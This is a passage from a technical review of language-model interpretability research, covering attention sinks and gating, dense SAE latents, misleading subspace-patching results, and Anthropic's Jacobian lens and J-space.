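| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation shrank the spikes but left the sinks in place. Computing the loss only on later positions made the spikes ten times larger and left far fewer sinks. None of these changes hurt language modelling. A model built only from attention layers still developed sinks and smaller spikes, so feed-forward networks are not required for either.

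The gate, introduced in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the activation at the current token, so the head can add almost nothing without needing a sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average peak activation from 1,053 to 94, and it slightly improved perplexity. Gating the value vectors instead reduced the peak to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, which is more evidence that sinks don't require spikes.

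Researchers agree less on what sinks are good for. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep attention from blending the tokens' activations too much. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' activations without the start marker. They also describe a head that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very short. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of heads form strong sinks.

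Gated models are evidence against Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts well. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context window to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. This result is still consistent with the weaker claim that models need some way to silence a head, whether a sink or a gate.

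Sun and colleagues (2026) link sinks to short contexts instead, because sinks mostly disappeared when they excluded early positions from the training loss. Raising the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens while keeping the early positions made little difference to the share of heads with sinks (42% against 46%). This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that training on longer contexts strengthens sinks.

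Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) say in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that production models now use gating. Their main example is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context window. They note that its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so it isn't clear that the sinks are gone. In their own experiments, gating did not have the effect reported in earlier work, but those experiments used models with only about a million parameters.

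An existing model may depend on its attention sinks, even though models can be trained without them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting the start marker can badly damage a model trained to rely on it, even if some of the heads that attend to the marker are expendable.

### Dense latents

Unlike massive activations, which are very large at a few tokens, dense latents are active on a large share of all tokens. Some researchers regarded them as a defect of SAE training and added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are an artefact. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens, and worked mostly with Gemma 2 2B.

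Dense latents tend to come in opposed pairs. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues scored latent i by

sᵢ = max over j of cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

If some latent j points almost exactly the opposite way on both counts, with cosines of −0.97, the score is 0.94. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An SAE needs two opposite latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, because a latent's coefficient can't be negative and each latent therefore covers only half of the line. As a result, the number of dense latents overstates the number of dense directions.

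Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned them too, but it learned almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as before. These results held for two dictionary sizes. Longer training also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

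The result shows that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it does not show that the model uses it. The control matched only the number of latents, and dense latents probably account for more of the activation than the ordinary latents in the control because they are active so often.

### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in the early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Near the output, "alphabet" latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that share a first letter. These made up about 20% of the dense latents at layer 25. It makes sense for position and alphabet latents to be dense, since every token has a position and every next token has a first letter.

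Another class of directions seems to change meaning with the text. One pair of latents from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and health care from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered along such pairs and used a language model to judge which side of the pair the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the result was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the model was given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The direction may represent whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. If its meaning does change with the text, labelling it from the texts that activate it would fail.

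"Nullspace" latents read from the directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, much like Cancedda's dark subspace. They made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. Removing one such pair made the model's predictions more confident, even though these directions barely affect any token's score directly. The effect again comes from normalisation, because a component along one of these directions makes the activation longer, and rescaling the activation to a fixed length then shrinks everything else, including the components that determine the scores. For example, two tokens with scores of 4 and 2 have probabilities of 88% and 12%, but if the extra length halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, removing the pair had much less effect.

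For some latents, the class describes where they lie but not what they do. Removing certain nullspace latents, for example, hardly affected confidence, so their function is unexplained. The "PCA" class, a pair of latents that mostly reconstructs the direction of greatest variance in the activations, also has no obvious interpretation. Sun and colleagues say the six classes together explain less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are blends of ordinary sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses, because a mixture of directions that are always active together reconstructs the activation just as well.

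### Variance and type of content

Position, part of speech and first letters relate more to a text's form than to its subject. If frequently active directions mostly carry such information, concepts might be found in less active ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report a pattern of this kind in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. Like Cancedda, they ranked directions using the unembedding matrix. Their "variance" is a property of that matrix, not of the activations, so it isn't comparable with figures such as the share of variance in the J-space.

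For each of 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or country and capital, they computed the average difference in activations. They then added directions, starting with the highest variance, until the set contained half of that difference's squared length. Across 17 models, the set accounted for 93% of the variance on average, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concepts therefore tend to lie in low-variance directions. By this measure, the tendency was absent in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE.

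Subtracting one activation from another could produce this result by itself, because it cancels whatever the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE latents and linear probe weights, which involve no subtraction, and found the same tendency in the few models they tried.

The evidence on syntax is weaker. Acharya and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom 10% of directions. The top directions did better in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, the bottom directions did better by 1.9 and 1.4 points. Qwen 3 4B followed the majority on English text, but on Chinese text it showed the same reversal as Qwen 2.5 3B. Nobody has explained the reversal. Probes on the whole activation reached 78–86% accuracy, far better than either set of directions in every model,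 so information about syntax is spread widely.

In steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B and two Llama models, adding the high-variance part of a concept vector disturbed predictions more than adding the low-variance part did. This was not the case in Qwen 2.5 3B or Mistral 7B. Acharya and colleagues chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

The contrast in the title is also less clear in their list of concepts. Sixteen of the 27 concepts are grammatical, such as verb endings and plurals, and the verb forms lay in low-variance directions about as much as the semantic contrasts did. A low-variance direction also doesn't have to represent a concept. Cancedda's dark subspace lies at the bottom of a similar ranking, and in Llama 2 its main contribution is the constant vector at the first token.

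## When changing a subspace works for the wrong reason

Even patching, the strongest of the four tests in section 1, can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens and reports two cases in real models.

### How a patch switches on a dormant direction

In a simple example, u and w are perpendicular directions of length one. The coordinate along u is +1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. The coordinate along w is 0 on every normal input, but if it were +1, later layers would respond as if the feature were present. Makelov and colleagues call directions like u causally disconnected and directions like w dormant.

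Patching either direction alone does nothing. Along u it changes a number that has no effect, and along w it replaces 0 with 0. But suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between them,

v = (u + w)/√2

from a run with the feature into a run without it. In (u, w) coordinates, the source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0). Their dot products with v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1):

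(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The coordinate along u is now 0, a value that doesn't occur in either run. The coordinate along w is 1, and the output changes as predicted. The two runs differed only along u, and the patch converted part of that difference into a change along w.

An equal mixture of u and w has the largest effect. If v lies at an angle α from u, the patch changes the coordinate along w by 2 cos α sin α, which peaks at 45°. Patching the whole plane replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0) and does not change the output. Patching a small subspace can therefore have an effect that patching a larger subspace containing it does not.

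### Name order in GPT-2

Such pairs of directions are especially likely among the neurons of a feed-forward network. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward network multiplies 3,072 neuron values by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values are disconnected. Since the neurons respond to the stream, a feature that other layers use will often show up in those dimensions too. Some combination of neurons could also write that feature to the stream, even if the network never does.

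Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in a task that other researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to attend to the other name and copy it. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier researchers had found that it contributes little.

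They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions for name order. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction on the layer 8 neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the average preference.

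| What they patched | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching all the neurons slightly helped the model, but patching one direction among them removed nearly half of its preference. As in the derivation, most of that effect depended on the disconnected component, which cannot influence the output by itself. This component had a length of about 0.65 and the connected component had a length of about 0.75, close to the equal mixture the derivation predicts.

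Patching 100-dimensional subspaces gave a similar result, which suggests the problem wasn't that a one-dimensional patch is too narrow to capture how the network represents name order. Makelov and colleagues also tried a feed-forward network with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real one's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect than the original. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the effect doesn't require the feed-forward network to have learned the task.

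They do accept the direction in the residual stream as a success. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive to is 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads already known to signal name order write to it differently for the two orders. Its location also supports this conclusion, because everything earlier layers have computed at that token position passes through the residual stream, whereas the signal can bypass a feed-forward network.

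### Factual recall and editing

The second case concerns factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the space of a layer's neuron activations so that patching along them from a sentence about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often worked, but they stopped working without the disconnected part of each direction. Patching all of the layer's neurons had a negligible effect.

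These patches closely resemble a method for editing facts permanently. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes a feed-forward network's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This is called a rank-one edit. For neuron values x, the edit and a patch along v change the network's output by

edit: (b·x)a

patch: (v·x_source − v·x)Wv

Subspace patching and ROME both measure x along one direction and add a multiple of one fixed vector. Makelov and colleagues found that a modified patch, in which v could have any length, closely approximated ROME in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of v, the patch scored below 0.001 for inserting the new fact, where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer.

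This could explain why other researchers had found that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. An edit is meant to change the model, so it is fine for it to use a dormant pathway. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, can also reject good directions.

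Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, since the second is always 0. Patching the third value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third value's direction, patching raised the output only to 1.8, an increase one-fifth as large.

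That figure depends on the length of the vector that remains. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than one. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through it, which is the same as rescaling it to length one and brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction in this network, halfway between the first and second hidden values, also passes the rescaled test, because with only one output, removing the disconnected part leaves the same line in both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence, because there the test separated a direction with independent support from one without it.

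Wu and colleagues also make a point that doesn't depend on the toy network. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model really uses can have a large disconnected part.

They also consider the experimental evidence weak. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the name sentences right, so they see a patch that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the other name, the patch has removed about half of the preference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against this objection that several heads share this job, so one component can matter without flipping the answer alone.

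The objection to the factual-recall patches is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may represent nothing more general than "give this answer". In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is less likely to explain the name-order result, because they tested that direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

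The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments on the name task, patching a direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions, while patching one in the layer 8 neurons flipped 4%. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper and Wu and colleagues' reply. The groups disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway produces the model's answer on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues also consider what the network can be made to do, and would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

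Patching along (u − w)/√2 changes the coordinate along w by −1, exactly cancelling the +1 from patching along v. The derivation therefore also allows us to describe the model as having two active pathways whose effects cancel, instead of one disconnected direction and one dormant one. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that strong features would cancel so precisely in layer after layer. The experiment with random weights supports them, since it produced a similar direction where there was no learned pathway. Their standard is more useful for questions about how a model reasons, because an explanation of reasoning has to cover the runs in which nobody intervened.

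### How common the problem is

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how often patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as (u − w)/√2 does in the derivation.

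In six models with up to a billion parameters, they compared patching the DAS direction with patching the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these 4,300 effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

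Patching some learned directions had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. In a film review given to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%. It had worked mostly by increasing the last word's attention to "cherished".

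The excess came largely from the training objective. DAS usually trains a direction to push the output further towards the desired answer, with no penalty for exceeding the whole-activation effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match that effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Using the difference between average activations, which involves no such training, also produced an effect close to the whole-activation effect on most tasks.

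Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation can't identify every misleading direction. In the toy network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching all three hidden values. By contrast, patching the name-order direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). When a direction has the larger effect, part of that effect's size comes from the method, but the direction may still correspond to something the model uses.

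Directions found without training can also change a network's output for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small classifier with a unit that is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive. On the classifier's four natural inputs, this sum is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit is never active. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one of the B inputs raises the sum to 0.5, which activates the unit. The network then classifies the input as A solely because of that unit.

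Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, shift activations outside their natural distribution. They consider this harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the shift, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. Adding a training term that pulls patched activations towards natural ones reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the patches less accurate. They caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

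Another precaution is to choose subspaces without looking at what patching them does. Huang and Hahn argue that their method for dividing the residual stream (section 1) avoids the illusion because it looks for subspaces that vary independently. In the derivation, the coordinates along v and (u − w)/√2 are always equal on normal inputs, so a method that looks for independence should not separate them.

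### A checklist for subspace interventions

None of the following checks is decisive alone. They are most informative when a researcher applies them to the same direction, layer and inputs as the original patch.

- Is the direction active in normal runs, in the part that affects later layers? Measuring the whole direction isn't enough. In the derivation, the coordinate along v is about ±0.71 on normal inputs, which looks active, but all of that variation comes from u. In the residual stream, hardly any direction is irrelevant to every later layer, so Makelov and colleagues checked which part the name-copying heads could read.

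- Does removing it do harm? This check needs care, because removal can itself switch on a dormant direction. Removing v from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the output through w. Removing u and w together gives (0, 0) and does no harm. A researcher should therefore also remove the part that affects later layers by itself, and a larger subspace containing the direction. If neither does harm, the direction is probably not needed, unless another component has compensated.

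- How does the effect compare with patching the whole activation? If the whole activation has no effect at that place, a successful patch of one direction is poor evidence that the model uses it there. If the direction merely has a larger effect, only the excess is suspect.

- Does the effect survive when other routes are held fixed? Freezing attention shows whether an effect depends on changed attention weights, and the J-space clamping controls in section 6 hold other parts of the activation fixed. Losing the effect isn't always a bad sign, since the real name-order signal works by redirecting attention. The route should match the one the model uses in normal runs. It is also worth checking whether the effect stays the same when an earlier component changes, which patching one place at a time generally can't show. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching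 Actually Establish?*, did this for two connected heads in the name task. They measured the later head's effect with the earlier head unchanged and then with it changed, setting the later head's output directly each time. The effect differed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, although they treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

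## The J-space: how it is found and what kind of object it is

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds directions by measuring how tiny changes in a model's activations affect its output, averaged over a thousand texts. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were looking for activations that put a model in a position to mention a concept, whether or not it is about to do so. The lens is not trained on any task, whereas the learned directions in section 4 were optimised for an effect on one task, and some of them worked through pathways that the model does not normally use. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions together.

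Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on other Claude models.

### Computing the lens

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, also reaches later positions. It therefore shifts the final-layer activation at position t and at every position after it. If the change is small enough, the shift at position t′ is a linear function of it, and the matrix of that function is the Jacobian

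∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is the rate at which coordinate i of the final activation changes as coordinate j of the middle activation changes. Each pair of positions in each text has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues combine these Jacobians as follows.

1. Run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled from data similar to its pretraining text.
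2. For each text, compute the Jacobians from layer ℓ to the final layer, for each position t and all positions t′ from t onwards.
3. Average over positions and texts to get a single matrix for the layer:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

4. To read an activation, multiply it by this matrix, then apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

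The lens replaces all the layers after ℓ with one matrix. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and researchers usually look at the ten or so highest. A token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U J_ℓ. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues leave out the last layer of Sonnet 4.5 because including it sometimes made the readouts noisier. Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the residual stream. After that, each readout takes little compute.

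### Why the lens uses an average

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how the model is using the concept in that text. Suppose moving an activation along one direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten texts. In one text, which asks for the capital of France, the move also raises the score of "Paris" by 3. In the other nine, it has no effect on "Paris". With the Jacobian from that one text, the lens would rank "Paris" above "France", by 3 to 1. With the average over all ten, "France" scores 1 and "Paris" scores 0.3. The average therefore describes what the activation could lead the model to say in many contexts and reduces the influence of effects specific to one text.

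Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the shift that v causes in the final activations. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the shifts agree across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). Shifts that disagree partly cancel in the average, so a direction with a = 3 and agreements of 0.5 and 0.4 has a response of 0.6, while one with a = 1 and agreements of 0.9 and 0.9 has a response of 0.81.

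The lens is therefore best at finding information that has a steady effect, such as the topic of a document. It tends to miss information whose effect changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, or depends heavily on context, even if the model needs that information. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that weights later positions by a wave instead of equally, which should pick out faster-changing information, but they have tried it only on a toy task.

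In four open models, J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with known hidden states, and the lens ranked those states in the predicted order in almost every run. Their theory describes the principal directions of the matrix J_ℓ, but the J-space uses one vector per token, each a mixture of those directions, so the theory applies to the J-space only indirectly.

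In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give another interpretation, in which J_ℓ approximates the best linear prediction of the model's average future final activation. The two are equal if activations are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of the massive values described in section 3. Yan and colleagues allow for the error this causes, and for the error from treating the later layers as linear. Both errors grew with distance from the output in Qwen3 8B.

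Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs are close together, so they mostly reflect the next few words. Other pairs involve particular positions that influence, or are influenced by, many other positions. When the lens was built from only the top 20% of pairs, a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. With only the top 1%, the average fell to 16.5.

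The details of how the J-lens is computed seem to matter less in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues got broadly similar results when they held attention patterns fixed, counted effects on only the current position, or counted effects on only later positions. Even a J-lens computed from ten texts outperformed the two older lenses in their tests.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens from section 1 is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the output. But according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each layer may store a concept along whichever direction suits later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens therefore works well in late layers and worse in earlier ones.

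The tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes it good at predicting the answer, but it can do so from an early clue and skip the intermediate steps.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires the model to identify a planet as Mars before answering "red". The J-lens shows "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but gives meaningless fragments before layer 58 (on a scale where 100 is the last layer). The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on.

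The comparison of the lenses used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found this concept most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for the rest, which included arithmetic and rhyme planning. The tuned lens did worst. It found almost nothing in the association and poetry prompts, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

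This comparison counts only intermediate concepts, so it favours a lens that ignores the answer. The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token, where the tuned lens is best and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But the two-step questions provide separate evidence that J-lens directions are closer to what the model uses. Ablating the direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much with the J-lens as with either alternative.

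Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful and say it captures much of the same structure. The tuned lens's early predictions are less informative than they look. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens has a trained matrix close to the identity and gets nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens from its constant vector, which is the same for every input.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

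The J-lens vectors can span the entire residual stream, because the vocabulary contains more tokens than the stream has dimensions. If they do, every activation is a combination of them, in infinitely many ways, so a space defined as all their combinations would exclude nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues instead limit the number of vectors. For a chosen k, usually no more than 25, the J-space at a layer is the set of activations of the form

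c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

where v₁ to vₖ are any k of the J-lens vectors. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, which contains all their nonnegative combinations, and the J-space is the union of these cones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Each has at most 25 dimensions, in a space of thousands.

A small example shows how the J-space differs from a subspace. Take three vectors in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7). With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their sum (1, 1) or the negative vector (−1, 0), both of which a subspace would contain. With k = 2, the J-space consists of three cones that together fill the plane. Whether an activation is in the J-space therefore depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary.

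The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Finding the nearest point exactly would require checking every cone, so in practice a step-by-step search approximates it. Unlike for a subspace, no single projection matrix can compute this component for every activation. "Ablating the J-space" therefore means finding the most active J-lens vectors at each position and removing them, so the removed directions differ between tokens.

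The paper's definitions are not entirely consistent. The formal definition in its appendix describes cones but measures distance to the full span of each set of k vectors, which also allows negative weights. In the example with k = 1, this would turn the three rays into three lines.

The highest-scoring tokens can differ from the tokens whose vectors appear in the sparse sum, because J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose tokens s and t have vectors v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation equals v_s. Token t still scores 0.6, although the sparse sum contains only v_s. The sparse sum usually gives a less repetitive list, since related words and spelling variants tend to score highly together.

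### Swapping two concepts

The same overlap complicates the concept swap from section 1, the experiment that Gurnee and colleagues use most. (Section 6 covers what the swap does to the model's answers.) They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute the coordinates

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to h. They then swap the two coordinates, written σ(c), and add the difference to the activation:

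h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Take the vectors above and h = (2.3, 0.4). Only v_t has a second coordinate, so the amount of t is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. That accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the first coordinate and leaves 2.0 for s. The coordinates are therefore (2.0, 0.5), and exchanging them gives

h_new = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6)

The pseudoinverse matters because each vector's dot product with h includes part of the other concept. The dot products are 2.3 and 1.7, which makes the concepts look almost equally present. If the researchers had exchanged these values instead of the pseudoinverse coefficients, the activation would have become (2.06, 0.88). That contains 1.4 of s and 1.1 of t, so s would still be the stronger concept.

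The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged, but it can change the scores of other tokens whose vectors overlap with these two. For example, the score of a token with the vector (0, 1) would go from 0.4 to 1.6. If v_s and v_t are equally long, the activation keeps its length, so the model's normalisation does not shrink or amplify the unchanged part.

Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the strength of the change. In the example, this gives (1.1, 2.8), with coordinates of −1.0 and 3.5. The negative coordinate, for s, puts this part of the activation outside the cone of the two vectors. A double-strength swap is therefore more likely to have the problem described in section 4, where an intervention works by creating a state the model does not normally reach.

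### Which layers have readable content

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. They place the start of meaningful J-space content at about layer 38 and its end at about layer 92. After that, the J-lens mostly shows the next token. Several measurements change at about the same depths:

- The J-lens's match with the model's next token is close to zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
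- In the middle layers, a token that ranks first at one position often ranks first at nearby positions too. This persistence is near chance in the early layers and falls again at the end.
- The scores concentrate on a few tokens only from about a third of the way through. Before that, they look close to random.
- In the early layers, the J-lens vectors occupy a small subspace. From about layer 38 they spread out over most of the residual stream.

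All of these measurements come from the lens, so they would look much the same whether early layers have nothing the model could put into words or have such content in a form the lens can't detect. The errors that Yan and colleagues measured in Qwen3 8B are a reason to suspect that the lens is missing content, since its linear approximation is worst at early layers, which have the most layers after them.

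One experiment provides evidence, without relying on the lens, that something in the model changes near layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers replaced the starting vector of a country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. They then measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two pure countries. In early layers, it moved smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The transition sharpened gradually between about layers 21 and 42. This result doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. For unmixed names, the country began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

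### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to the sparse sum one at a time. They stopped when the next vector improved the reconstruction less than one from an equally large set of random directions would. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers. Anthropic's summary describes this as "a few dozen concepts", but the paper's wording is more cautious because several vectors may jointly represent one concept.

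With that many vectors, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions explain. The 6–7% in section 1 was instead the J-space's share of vectors for individual concepts. Neither figure measures influence, as section 1 showed. Ostrow and colleagues give a reason to expect variance and influence to differ. Variance is not one of the three factors that they find determine the lens's response, and they prove that a direction the lens responds to strongly can account for an arbitrarily large or small share of the variance.

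Most SAE features also lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to each feature's direction and measured how strongly the scores concentrated on a few tokens. They excluded features that mainly promote the next word, since these also have concentrated scores. The share that passed peaked at about 15%. One feature that passed responds to numeric limits in many wordings, such as "strictly positive", and its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages. The features that failed were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

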